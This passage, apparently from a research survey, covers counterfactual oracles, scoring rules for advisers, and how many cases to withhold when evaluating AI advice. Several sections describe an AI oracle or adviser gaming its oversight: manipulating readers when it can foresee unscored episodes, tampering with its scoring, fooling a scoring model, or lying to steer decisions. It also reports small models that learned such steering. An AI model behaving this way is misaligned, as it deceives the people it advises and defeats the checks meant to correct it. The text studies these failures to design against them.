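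If the system can't predict which cases people will label, it can't behave well only in those cases. Christiano describes this as a formal guarantee that training and deployment cases can't differ noticeably, so a system that behaves well in training must also behave well in deployment.

The guarantee applies to frequent behavior. If a system makes a bad decision in 2% of live cases, about 2% of a large labelled sample will also be bad. But people can easily miss rare failures. If they check 0.001% of decisions, they have about a 90% chance of missing all of the first 10,000 bad ones. Random labelling alone therefore offers little protection against a single disastrous decision.

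Christiano expects the method to be overkill in most cases and says developers should use a less demanding method if this one takes a lot of resources. He would be surprised, for example, if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training cases. He values the method mainly because it shows that developers can keep training and deployment alike with fairly few resources, even in extreme cases.

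### Four features that the proposals share

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that the counterfactual oracle and counterfactual oversight are the same method. Counterfactual oversight simply applies it to predicting human judgments. Dai identifies four essential features:

| Feature | Predicting a company's profit | Predicting a supervisor's judgment |
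|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | A program compares the forecast with the actual profit | A program compares the prediction with the actual judgment |
| Independent labels | Nobody who could affect the profit sees the forecast | The supervisor doesn't see the prediction |
| Online learning | The oracle keeps learning from erased episodes | The system keeps learning from checked decisions |
| Random choice of training episodes | An erasure event | A biased coin |

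In these terms, an erasure just means that the system has picked the current episode for training. Dai adds that the people or systems producing the label may see the question, as long as the oracle's answer stays isolated until scoring.

Online learning lets the oracle adjust when the world changes, but Dai cautions that an oracle built with current methods could perform very badly while it adjusts. Choosing the training episodes at random ensures that this bad performance will also appear in training, but doesn't prevent it.

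Stripe's fraud model comes close to having all four features. Its labels come from card owners, who don't see the fraud score, and its training data includes a random sample of the payments it would have blocked. A payments company can therefore use much of this design even if it isn't concerned about AI safety.

### What the guarantee assumes

The argument that manipulation brings the oracle no reward depends on five assumptions. Critics also raise objections that apply even if all five hold. These concern repeated questions, several oracles that influence one another, and systems that learn a different aim from the one they were trained for.

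The scoring must be secure, because an oracle that could tamper with the scoring program could give itself a perfect score without predicting anything. Dai at first argued that this couldn't happen if the program only measured the distance between a stored answer and an independent label, but later doubted this. In the discussion of Dai's post, Turner objected that the score comes from a physical machine, which the oracle's output could in principle affect.

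The oracle must be unable to predict or influence the random draw. An oracle that could foresee erasures could answer honestly in hidden episodes and manipulate its readers in all the others, and training would never correct it. With squared error, a hidden answer scores zero at best and a published answer always scores zero, so an oracle that could influence the draw would gain by preventing erasures. If hidden answers always scored above zero, it would gain by causing erasures.

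An erasure must also hide the answer completely. Armstrong requires that, once an erasure has happened, the probability of each outcome does not depend on what the answer was. If an employee glimpses an erased profit forecast and buys shares, this condition fails.

The reward must depend on a single episode. In *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong requires the oracle to receive its reward by the end of each episode and to answer no further questions before then. The oracle must also aim only to do well in the current episode, because otherwise it might give a poor answer now to make later questions easier.

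Finally, a program must be able to score the answer before the episode ends, which rules out many useful questions. Armstrong concedes that users can't ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify terms.

Contest entrants found ways to get more open-ended help. One proposed that if the oracle's answer is hidden, its users should wait a week and then write the most useful message they could have sent to their past selves. The oracle has to predict that message, which could contain anything from scientific papers to the locations of disasters. Another entrant proposed asking the oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over a future period. A machine-learning model would measure how similar the predicted posts are to the real ones. Making a question more open-ended can make its scoring less secure, and the entrant admitted that the oracle might learn to write text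 that fools this model, in which case a simpler measure would be needed.

Questions about which of several actions to take are harder to score, because a hidden episode shows the result of only the action people chose.

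## Why an adviser on several options needs each option to have a chance

Suppose a factory manager can repair a broken machine in two ways. An adviser knows that repair A has a 60% chance of working and repair B has a 10% chance. The manager asks for a forecast for each repair and then has to pick one. If she picks A, nobody learns whether B would have worked, so she can't score the forecast for B.

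In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for choosing among several options. Traders forecast the result of each option, and the decision maker takes the option with the best forecast. Bets on the other options are void, so nobody wins or loses money on them. In 2010 Othman and Sandholm pointed out that this arrangement can reward traders for lying about their forecasts.

### Talking down the better option

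Suppose the manager always makes the repair with the higher forecast and scores the adviser by minus the squared error. This is a proper scoring rule, so it would reward honesty if the forecast couldn't affect her choice.

If the adviser is honest, the manager makes repair A and his expected score is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If he reports 5% for A and an honest 10% for B, she makes repair B and his expected score is −0.1 × 0.9 = −0.09. He scores better with B because a likely failure is easier to forecast than an outcome close to a coin toss. His lie about A doesn't lower his score, since nobody tries A, but it reduces the manager's chance of a working machine from 60% to 10%.

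A scoring rule is symmetric if it scores only accuracy and doesn't favor any outcome over another. *Joint Scoring Rules* recounts Othman and Sandholm's proof that no symmetric rule for a single adviser can ensure honesty about the best option if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best.

Traders in a decision market have a slightly different motive for lying, because the market pays them for improving on the previous forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager hiring one of two software developers. The market puts the weaker candidate's chance of finishing on time at 60% and the stronger candidate's at 80%. A trader agrees with the 80% but believes the weaker candidate's chance is 70%. If she only corrects the weaker candidate's figure, the manager hires the stronger one and she earns nothing. If she also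 pushes the stronger candidate's figure below 70%, the manager hires the weaker one and she gets paid for her correction.

### The full-support theorem

A decision rule turns an adviser's forecasts into a probability of taking each option. It has full support if every option has a nonzero probability whatever the forecasts are. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that some scoring rule strictly rewards honest forecasts for all the options if and only if the decision rule has full support. A strict reward means that any other forecast has a lower expected score.

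The theorem assumes a finite number of options and outcomes, and a decision maker who sees only the result of the option she takes. It also assumes that advisers care only about their expected payment, so they don't mind risk and have no preference between the options themselves, and that each adviser tries to do well on the current forecast rather than mislead other traders to profit later.

To see why full support is necessary, suppose there is no chance that the manager will choose repair B. Suppose also that two advisers agree about repair A, but one thinks B has a 10% chance of working and the other thinks 90%. Whether B would work never affects the score, so any given report has the same expected score for both advisers. The same report is therefore best for both, even though it can't be honest for both.

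If every option has a chance, the decision maker can get honest forecasts by dividing the score by the probability of the option she took. Let d(a) be the probability of taking option a, and let s(a) be the adviser's expected score on that option if she takes it. The expected total is then

Σ d(a) × s(a)/d(a) = Σ s(a)

This is the same cancellation as in inverse-propensity weighting. The adviser's expected score is the same as if the manager tested every option, so he gains nothing by steering her choice.

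Suppose that 5% of the time, the manager makes the repair with the lower forecast. An honest adviser now expects a score of −0.24 for A and −0.09 for B, a total of −0.33. If the adviser instead reports 5% for A, his expected score on A is −(0.6 × 0.95² + 0.4 × 0.05²), or about −0.54, and his total is about −0.63. The lie still makes her choose B most of the time, but it lowers his expected score in the rare cases where she tries A.

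The division matters as much as the random choice. Without it, honesty would score −0.23 on average and the lie −0.11, so the adviser would still score better by lying. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If students know that some questions are more likely to be graded, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and giving the less likely questions more weight when they are graded.

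The theorem has a small exception when a single adviser's forecast determines the decision. A scoring rule can then be strict even if some options have no chance after certain forecasts. But every such forecast is extremely close to one after which every option has a chance, and Chen and colleagues doubt that the exception has much practical use.

### What the random choice costs

To get honest forecasts, the manager must accept some failed repairs and make larger payments. The table shows both for an honest adviser. The last column shows the largest penalty possible under the squared-error rule for any forecast for the less likely option.

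| Chance of making the worse repair | Chance that the machine works | Largest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.5% | 20 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 59.95% | 1,000 |

If ε is the probability of the less likely option, the largest penalty is 1/ε. The honest adviser's expected score is −0.33 in every row, but the most he can lose on a single decision grows as ε shrinks. If one point is worth $100, a forecast could cost him $100,000 in the last row. Few advisers would sign that contract, and an adviser who worries about rare large losses doesn't fit the theorem's assumption that he cares only about the expected payment.

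A different scoring rule can't avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues show that if the probability of any option can come arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit to what a decision market might have to pay out. A decision maker with a fixed budget must therefore accept some minimum chance of taking an option she thinks is worse.

The decision maker doesn't have to fix the probabilities in advance. She can read the forecasts, give the worst options very small chances, and then divide the adviser's payment by the probability she gave the option that was drawn. This makes her less likely to have to take a terrible option, but it increases the payment if she does.

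Choosing at random sacrifices little when no option does much harm. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 published findings would hold up if someone repeated the experiments. The researchers promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest market prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the other 17. They also divided payoffs by each study's probability of selection, so payoffs for a study with a 2 in 17 chance were multiplied by 8.5. Without the random draw, traders would have had a reason to bet only on the studies most likely to be chosen.

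Ten of the 12 studies that traders trusted most replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 they trusted least. The prices were informative, but the researchers didn't run a matching market without the random draw, so the result doesn't show how much the draw contributed to the prices' accuracy.

### Why an empty promise doesn't work

The manager might promise to choose at random but then always make the repair that looks better. Suppose she announces a 5% chance of making the worse-looking repair and divides the adviser's score by the announced probability of the repair she makes. If he realizes she won't randomize, he expects a score of −0.24/0.95, or about −0.25, from honesty and −0.09/0.95, or about −0.09, from giving a falsely low forecast for A. Lying again gives him the higher expected score, because his false forecast will never be tested.

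A false promise to give each option a chance can work as long as advisers believe it. Chen and colleagues observe that advisers' incentives depend on how they expect to be scored, but concede that a promise to risk a bad action may not be credible. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices.

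Even occasionally breaking the promise can ruin the incentive. If the manager draws at random but draws again whenever the result looks too dangerous, the dangerous options have no chance of being chosen. An adviser can then say anything about those options that keeps her from choosing them.

Even if nobody exposes a bluff, it doesn't work on an AI adviser that learns from its scores, because training can correct a forecast only when someone takes the option and observes the result. If the worse option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being taken, then 10,000 decisions will produce only about ten results for it. *Joint Scoring Rules* makes the related point that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

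### Paying the adviser in shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a decision maker who always follows her adviser's recommendation and never chooses at random. She pays him based on his report and the result. They propose making his payment a share of what she gains from the result.

Suppose a working machine is worth $1,000 to the manager and she promises the adviser 5% of that. Recommending A then earns him $30 on average and recommending B earns him $5, so he no longer has any reason to prefer a predictable failure.

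To find out how good repair A is, the manager can sell the adviser shares that each pay $1 if the machine works. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. If the adviser recommends A, each share is worth 60 cents to him, so he buys until the price reaches 60 cents and expects a profit of $17.70. The adviser's purchases show the manager that he thinks A has a 60% chance of working. If he recommended B, he would stop at 10 cents and expect a profit of only 45 cents.

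This method gets the manager the best recommendation and its expected value, but it doesn't strictly reward the adviser for honesty about anything else that might happen. Suppose two investments each have an expected profit of $5 million. One earns exactly that, and the other has an equal chance of earning nothing or $10 million. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment scheme that always encourages the best recommendation can't also strictly reward the adviser for revealing which kind of investment he is recommending. A bonus for forecasting the details would make predictable investments more attractive to him, and he might recommend one even when another had a higher expected profit.

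A repair has only two possible outcomes, so the manager can work out A's chances from its expected value. But all she learns about B is that the adviser doesn't think it is better. If the part for A turns out to be out of stock, she has to ask him again. Random choice with the divided score would have given her honest forecasts for both repairs from the start.

Shares are also harder to use with several advisers. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, the decision maker can't let any adviser profit from the project's failure, so advisers can't bet against it. She also can't pay advisers according to how much their reports change her mind, as a prediction market does. An adviser whose information turns out to be worthless may still expect to earn something.

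The method requires the decision maker to put a number on her success, which is easy for a company's profits but difficult for many other goals. *Joint Scoring Rules* warns that the method can also fail if the outcome changes what she wants or whether she can report it honestly. With an AI adviser, this failure could bring back the reward for manipulating people that the counterfactual oracle was designed to remove.

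### Two competing advisers

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a way to choose the best option every time without measuring success. The decision maker asks two advisers who have the same information and rewards each one with its own score minus the other's. For each option, she believes the more favorable forecast.

Suppose one adviser tells the factory manager that repair A has a 5% chance of working, and the other honestly says 60%. The manager makes repair A, and the liar's expected score is 0.30 below the honest adviser's. If the liar instead claims that repair B has a 70% chance, she makes repair B and the expected gap is 0.36. Steering her towards a predictable repair gives neither adviser an advantage, because it raises both scores equally.

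Under this rule, the advisers have a strict reason to be honest about the repair she makes, but not about the other one. She can get strict honesty about both without a random draw if she always takes an option on which the advisers disagree, and takes the best-looking one only when they agree on everything. An adviser who lies about an option then causes her to take it, and scores worse than an honest rival. The full-support theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules under which honesty scores best whatever the other advisers report. But this second rule fails if either adviser makes even a slight error, because the error creates a disagreement and she must then take the disputed option, whether or not she prefers it.

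The decision maker can instead choose at random among several options. If she has competing advisers, she can limit the random choice to options she would be willing to take, which excludes the disastrous ones.

The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. The paper also tested the idea on small models in a made-up environment with eight actions. Without competition, the models learned to steer the choice towards predictable actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving earlier than with competition.

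### An adviser who cares about the choice

An adviser may also want a particular option for reasons unrelated to the score. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, gives the example of a division manager who forecasts demand for a product and would like the company to expand her factory. The company will observe demand whether or not it expands, so it can always score her forecast. But it doesn't know how much she wants the expansion.

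Cowgill proves that if managers with two different stakes could each hold any belief about demand, a contract that asks only for a forecast can't both guarantee exact honesty and let the forecast affect the decision. This is true even if the two stakes are almost equal.

Two honest managers with the same belief about demand but different stakes in expansion make the same report and get the same contract. As the probability they assign to high demand rises, each manager's expected payoff changes at a rate set by the gap between the contract's payments for high and low demand. That rate is the same for both managers, so the difference between their expected payoffs can't change with their belief. This difference equals the difference in their stakes times the probability of expansion, so the probability of expansion can't change with the forecast.

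If the company knew the manager's stake, it could adjust her pay to cancel it out. Otherwise it can ask her to report both her stake and her forecast, but it may have to pay her extra to be truthful about both.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies the same conflict in paid advice from language models and other advisers. If every misleading report lowers the adviser's expected score by at least some fixed amount, the company can pay enough for accuracy to outweigh the adviser's limited interest in the decision. Higher payments don't help if the adviser can influence its own grading, because they also increase what it can gain from that influence.

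## How many cases must be withheld

The factory manager who makes the worse-looking repair 5% of the time gets honest forecasts, but some machines break as a result. Withholding advice can also do harm, because if the advice works, the people who go without it do worse. A low withholding rate limits this harm but can leave the evaluator with an estimate too imprecise to use.

### The smaller group sets the precision

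Suppose a group of hospitals sees 100,000 patients a year. A bad event happens to 5% of patients without an AI's advice and to 4% with it. The hospitals don't know these rates, so they withhold the advice at random to estimate the difference.

Let p₀ be the event rate without advice, p₁ the rate with it, N the number of cases and ε the withholding rate. The variance of the estimated difference is

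p₀(1 − p₀)/(εN) + p₁(1 − p₁)/((1 − ε)N)

When the two rates are close, this is roughly p(1 − p)[1/(εN) + 1/((1 − ε)N)]. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

At a withholding rate of 2%, the first term is 0.0475/2,000 and the second is 0.0384/98,000, which gives a standard error of 0.49 percentage points. The true difference of one percentage point is about two standard errors, only just enough to be statistically significant. The hospitals therefore have about a 50% chance of detecting the benefit.

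| Withholding rate | Standard error (points) | Chance of detecting the benefit | Extra events from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.69 | 30% | 10 |
| 2% | 0.49 | 53% | 20 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 89% | 50 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 99% | 100 |
| 50% | 0.13 | Over 99% | 500 |

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect, and statisticians usually aim for at least 80%. Reaching 80% here takes about 3,850 withheld cases.

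At a 2% rate, the withheld arm accounts for 98% of the variance, so collecting more advised cases barely improves precision. If the hospitals had ten million patients and still withheld advice from only 2,000, the standard error would fall from 0.491 to 0.487. Precision depends mainly on the number of withheld cases rather than their share. A company with ten million cases could therefore detect the same one-point benefit by withholding advice in 0.04% of them.

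If withholding advice had no drawbacks, the best rate would be close to half. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the statistician Neyman's rule, which divides people between two arms in proportion to the standard deviation of outcomes in each arm. In this example, the rule would withhold advice from 53% of patients.

### Rare events and diluted effects

Measuring an effect on rare events takes far more cases. Suppose the event rate is 0.5% without the advice and 0.4% with it, so the advice still prevents one event in five. A 2% holdout would then contain about ten events, and the standard error of its event rate, 0.16 percentage points, would exceed the true difference of 0.1 points. Even withholding advice from half the patients would give only 66% power.

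A rule of thumb is to count events instead of people. If the advice prevents one event in five, detecting that reduction with 80% power requires nearly 200 events in the withheld arm, however rare events are, provided that the advised arm is much larger. If the advice prevents only one event in ten, the withheld arm needs nearly 800.

Effects are also hard to detect when most people in the comparison never use the thing under test. *MoodBar* (2014) studies a Wikipedia feature that let new users send feedback, which at most 2.5% of them did. The researchers calculated that they needed 130,763 users without the feature to detect its effect on how many stayed. That would have required switching it off for at least 82 days, but they switched it off for only two weeks.

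If advice can matter for only one patient in ten, the difference across all patients is a tenth of the difference among those who could benefit. Detecting the smaller difference takes about a hundred times as many cases, if outcomes vary as much among all patients as among those who could benefit. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing only the cases in which the advice would have appeared, as the overdose trial with hidden risk flags does. The need to identify those cases is another reason to compute the output before withholding it.

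The formula also assumes that cases are independent. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) shows by simulation that the standard calculation gives too small a sample when each user contributes several similar sessions. The sample is also too small when an evaluator randomizes whole clinics or clinicians. With m cases per clinician, the required number of cases is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. The second Nairobi trial had about 94 patients per clinician. If r were 2%, its 9,691 patients would provide as much information as about 3,400 independent ones.

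### Withholding advice to retrain a score

A hospital may also need withheld cases to refit a risk score, because the score has already influenced every other patient's outcome. Chislett and colleagues describe three choices: leave the score alone, update it without withheld cases, or update it with them. The standard for comparison is an imaginary oracle that always knows, at no cost, what every patient's current risk would be without the score's advice.

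| Strategy | What goes wrong | Extra harm per person as the population grows |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | The score goes out of date | Doesn't shrink |
| Update on everyone's records | The old score has changed the outcomes | Doesn't shrink |
| Update on withheld cases | Some people go without the score, and the new score has sampling error | Shrinks towards zero |
| Ideal oracle | Nothing | None |

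A simple model shows why the holdout gets better as the population grows. Suppose that N people pass through the hospital in a fixed period, during which conditions drift at a steady pace. The hospital refits the score after each fraction δ of the period, and withholds it from n randomly chosen people each time. Leaving out constants, the total extra harm is

n/δ + N/n + Nδ

The hospital refits 1/δ times, so n/δ people go without the score. The N/n term is the harm from sampling error. Estimates based on n people are typically off by about 1/√n, and the harm grows with the square of the error, because a slightly wrong score changes treatment mainly for borderline patients, who have little to gain or lose. The last term is the harm from drift, which grows as the score gets more out of date the longer the hospital waits between refits.

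The product of the three terms is N² whatever n and δ are, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. They are equal when n is N^(1/3) and δ is 1/N^(1/3), and each term is then N^(2/3). With a thousand times as many people, the total harm grows only a hundredfold, so the harm per person falls to a tenth.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that updating on a holdout reduces the frequency of adverse outcomes to an asymptotically optimal level, and they argue that there is often no competitive alternative. The simple model is consistent with this result, because its extra harm per person approaches zero. Its exponent is less certain, because it depends on how fast the harm from sampling error falls. If that harm fell only as fast as 1/√n, the total extra harm would grow as N^(3/4). The saving comes from having more people in the same period. A hospital that runs for ten times as long should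 expect ten times the harm, because conditions continue to drift.

### Ten thousand pregnancies

In *ASPRE example*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025) calculate a holdout size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous high-blood-pressure condition in pregnancy. They imagine a region of five million people that refits the score every five years, a period with about 400,000 pregnancies. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk, which cuts their risk by about 63%. The calculation counts only pre-eclampsia cases as harm.

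Under existing guidelines, without the score, about 2.35% of pregnancies would lead to pre-eclampsia. With a score trained on n withheld pregnancies, the rate is

0.0203 + 0.347/n^0.889

This is the score's learning curve, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues fitted to simulated patients. The total number of cases is then

0.0235n + (0.0203 + 0.347/n^0.889)(400,000 − n)

The minimum is 8,172 cases, with a holdout of 10,271 pregnancies (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). Putting other sizes into the formula shows how much a wrong choice would cost:

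| Pregnancies withheld | Expected cases over five years |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,404 |
| 2,000 | 8,269 |
| 5,000 | 8,189 |
| 10,271 | 8,172 |
| 20,000 | 8,187 |
| 40,000 | 8,243 |

If nobody used the score, there would be about 9,415 cases. A perfectly trained score that needed no holdout would reduce that to 8,101. The best holdout results in 71 more cases than that, about 34 because women in the holdout don't get the score and the other 37 because the score everyone else gets is imperfect.

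The best holdout size depends on assumptions that are hard to make precise, but the total is much less sensitive to the size chosen. Halving or doubling the best size adds only about 15 cases to the total. Using a fifth of the best size adds about 93, and using five times the best size adds about 106.

The assumed harm of withholding matters because the score lowers the rate by only about a third of a percentage point. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues put the standard error of the 2.35% figure at about a tenth of a point. If the figure were higher by that much, the best size would be about 8,900, and if it were lower by that much, about 12,500. If the score's advantage over existing guidelines were twice as large, the best size would be about 7,100, and if it were half as large, about 14,800.

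The learning curve matters about as much. When Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues used a method that doesn't rely on the exact shape of the curve, the best holdout size was 13,313, with a plausible range from 9,210 to 17,619. A larger population needs a larger holdout, though it makes up a smaller share of the population. With four million pregnancies, the formula gives a holdout of about 34,700, or 0.9% instead of 2.6%.

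The calculation ignores timing by giving the new score to everyone outside the holdout, although that score can't exist until the withheld pregnancies have ended. Withholding scores from everyone would supply enough cases in about seven weeks, while withholding them from 2.6% of women would take the full five years. The calculation also assumes refitting every five years and doesn't test whether another interval would be better.

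The best holdout size for retraining the score may be too small to show that the score works. If the region withheld the score from 10,271 women, it would have only about a 56% chance of detecting that the score reduces pre-eclampsia. To raise that chance to 80%, it would have to withhold the score from about 18,000 women. A hospital should therefore decide what it wants to learn from the holdout before choosing its size.

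### Different rates for different groups

An evaluator can withhold advice more often from some groups than from others and then weight the results, as with logged data. The best rates for estimating the overall no-advice outcome follow from a short calculation. For each group, let w be its share of the population, σ the standard deviation of its outcomes without advice, c the cost of withholding advice from one person and ε the withholding rate. Then, adding over groups,

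variance = (1/N) × Σ wσ²/ε

total cost = N × Σ wcε

Raising ε slightly in one group reduces the variance at a rate of wσ²/(Nε²) and increases the cost at a rate of Nwc. If the first rate divided by the second were higher in one group than in another, the evaluator could reduce the variance at no extra cost by moving some withholding to that group. At the best allocation, σ²/(cε²) is therefore the same in every group, so

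ε is proportional to σ/√c

The withholding rate should rise in proportion to the spread of outcomes and fall with the square root of the cost.

Suppose that 90,000 of the 100,000 hospital patients are at low risk, with a no-advice event rate of 2%, and 10,000 are at high risk, with a rate of 32%. Advice prevents a fifth of the events in each group. The table compares three ways to withhold advice, each of which leads to 20 extra events:

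| Rule | Low-risk rate | High-risk rate | Standard error of the no-advice rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.444 |
| Proportional to spread | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.549 |
| Proportional to spread/√cost | 2.2% | 1.9% | 0.442 |

High-risk patients' outcomes vary more, so a rule based only on this variation withholds advice from them more often. But withholding advice from a high-risk patient does 16 times as much harm as withholding it from another patient, so the rule that also accounts for harm withholds it from high-risk patients slightly less often than from others.

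The best rule hardly improves on a flat rate here because the spread and √c nearly cancel. Both grow roughly with the square root of the risk when events are fairly rare and advice prevents the same fraction of them in every group. Uneven rates are worthwhile when some cases have a high expected loss but a predictable outcome, like Stripe's highest-scoring payments. If c is the expected loss to fraud and all payments are the same size, the rule makes the rate proportional to √(1 − p), where p is the probability of fraud. A payment that is 99% likely to be fraudulent should then go through about a seventh as often as one at 50%.

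### Getting more from each withheld case

Chance differences between the arms add noise. If the withheld arm happens to contain more than its share of high-risk patients, its event rate will be too high. Covariate adjustment corrects for these differences using facts recorded before the random draw, such as age or the AI's hidden prediction. If those facts explain 17% of the variation in outcomes, the hospital needs about 17% fewer withheld cases. In the example, separating the low-risk and high-risk patients is enough to achieve this reduction.

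The usual adjustment for a covariate can make the estimate less precise when the arms are unequal in size, and with a holdout one arm is nearly always much larger than the other. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, describes how the statistician Freedman showed this. *Regression analysis for covariate-adaptive randomization* (2020) reports the same problem in trials that balance their arms on patients' traits, and notes that the calculated margin of error can be too small.

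The problem comes from fitting one slope to both arms. Suppose that each extra point of predicted risk goes with one extra point of actual risk in the withheld arm, but with 0.2 points less actual risk in the advised arm, because doctors treat the highest scorers most aggressively. With 98% of patients in the advised arm, the common slope is about −0.18. If the hospital uses that slope to correct the withheld arm, the correction goes in the wrong direction, and the variance rises by 6% or 7% instead of falling by 17%.

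Fitting a separate slope in each arm solves this. *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* (2012) proves that such an adjustment can't reduce precision in large samples. A holdout with only a hundred events is not a large sample, so it makes sense to adjust for one good predictor rather than dozens. Adjustment also changes the best withholding rates, because they then depend on the spread in outcomes that the covariates leave unexplained, as *Sigmoid-FTRL* (2025) shows for the two arms of an experiment.

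Measuring a score's accuracy is harder than measuring an event rate, since only the withheld arm shows what happens without intervention. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, found a way to use the treated arm too. They estimate each treated patient's chance of having the event without treatment, and weight the treated patients to resemble those who would or wouldn't have had it. They also make a second estimate by subtracting the estimated effect of treatment from the treated patients' actual outcomes, and average the two estimates.

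The method was tested at a Michigan hospital that had randomly assigned discharged patients to receive a check-in phone call. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model predicted readmission better than its existing index. Reaching 80% power required a trial of more than 1,000 people when only the patients who got no call were used, but 200 with the method.

That is a large saving, but greater power doesn't guarantee accuracy. Averaging the results from both arms needed only about 500 people, but it is biased. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the quality of the auxiliary estimates. Their formula weights each arm by its share of patients. In the Michigan trial, 58% of patients were in the treated arm. With a 2% holdout, 98% of the weight would fall on the reconstructed outcomes, and the hospital would have to learn how to reconstruct them from the 2%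 of cases withheld. The method may therefore be least reliable when the fewest cases are withheld.

### Stopping early

If the advice is clearly helping, the hospital may want to stop withholding it before the planned end. But repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test makes a false positive more likely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys about made-up political candidates in which no trait had any effect. More than 90% of the simulations had produced at least one false positive under repeated conventional testing by the time they reached 100 million respondents.

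Anytime-valid tests allow for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. In the same simulations, they kept the share of false positives below 5%. But with a common version, the normal mixture, the 95% interval is always at least 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary one. Matching the precision of a single planned test would take about 2.4 times as many cases, although the hospital may still be able to stop early if the effect is large.

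Another approach is to predict the result of the planned test and stop when that result is nearly certain. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) shows how to do this while still controlling false positives. *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) tried a related method on 345 real experiments from one month:

| Stopping rule | Launches recommended | Not a success if run to completion |
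|---|---|---|
| Informal rule with unadjusted peeking | 78 | 50 |
| Always-valid test | 32 | 17 |
| Predicted final result | 26 | 8 |

The comparison favors prediction partly because it scores every rule against the final result, which is what the prediction method is designed to forecast. A change that looks neutral at the end may still have a small benefit. The always-valid test limits the chance that a useless change passes, but it doesn't limit the share of passing changes that are useless, so the 17 disappointing launches don't contradict its guarantee.

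Early stopping biases the estimated effect even when the test is valid. Suppose the hospitals check their 2% holdout halfway through the year and stop if the benefit is significant by the ordinary test. With 1,000 withheld cases, the estimated benefit must be at least 1.36 points to be significant. The true benefit is one point, so whenever the hospitals stop early in favor of the advice, their estimate is too high.

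A hospital that stops withholding the score also stops collecting outcomes the score hasn't influenced, which it still needs if it plans to refit the score. That need doesn't justify keeping every holdout forever. *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, observes that most long-term holdouts end without anybody learning anything. It recommends them only when there is a clear objective, such as finding out whether an effect lasts.

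### Changing the rate along the way

An adaptive design uses early results to set later withholding rates. It can aim for a more precise estimate by assigning more people to the arm whose outcomes vary more. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) shows that this can be more precise than an even split in moderate samples if the variability differs enough between arms. In the hospital example, the variability is nearly equal, and even a perfect allocation would reduce the estimate's variance by only 0.3%.

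Researchers can instead try to protect people by moving them to the arm that seems better. This prevents more harm, but *Efficient Statistical Estimation for Sequential Adaptive Experiments with Implications for Adaptive Designs* (2025) expects such designs to give noisier estimates of the effect than designs based on Neyman's rule. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves that, in experiments where people can affect one another, the total loss must grow in proportion to N if the error shrinks as fast as 1/√N. A permanent holdout at a fixed rate follows this pattern.

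Lin and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of the typical estimation error and the average loss per person, where the choice of weights is a value judgment. The best design gives each inferior option a number of cases that grows as N^(2/3), so its share of the total shrinks as N grows. If the hospitals gave equal weight to one point of standard error and one point of the average event rate, they would withhold advice from about 10% of 100,000 patients, but only about 2.3% of ten million.

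Changing the withholding rate can bias an analysis that ignores the change. Suppose the advice has no effect, and the event rate is 6% in January and 4% in February, with 50,000 patients each month. The hospitals withhold advice from 10% of patients in January and 2% in February. Over both months, the event rate is 5.7% in the withheld arm and 5.0% in the advised arm, so the advice appears to prevent events. The difference arises only because most of the withheld patients came in January, when the event rate was higher. Analysts can remove it by comparing the arms within each month or by using the withholding rate on the day to weight each patient.

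## Whether withheld cases show a world without the AI

Withholding the output in more cases reduces chance error, but it doesn't remove any influence the AI still has on those cases. A hospital can hide today's score from its doctors, but they may still follow habits they formed while using last year's scores. The withheld cases then show what happens when the output is briefly missing, which can be quite different from what would have happened if the hospital had never used the AI.

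Carry-over occurs when people's earlier exposure to the AI still affects them after an evaluator withholds its output. Spillover occurs when the AI affects them through other people. Refusal makes a study's participants unrepresentative if the people who rely most on the AI won't go without it.

### Switching X's feed on and off

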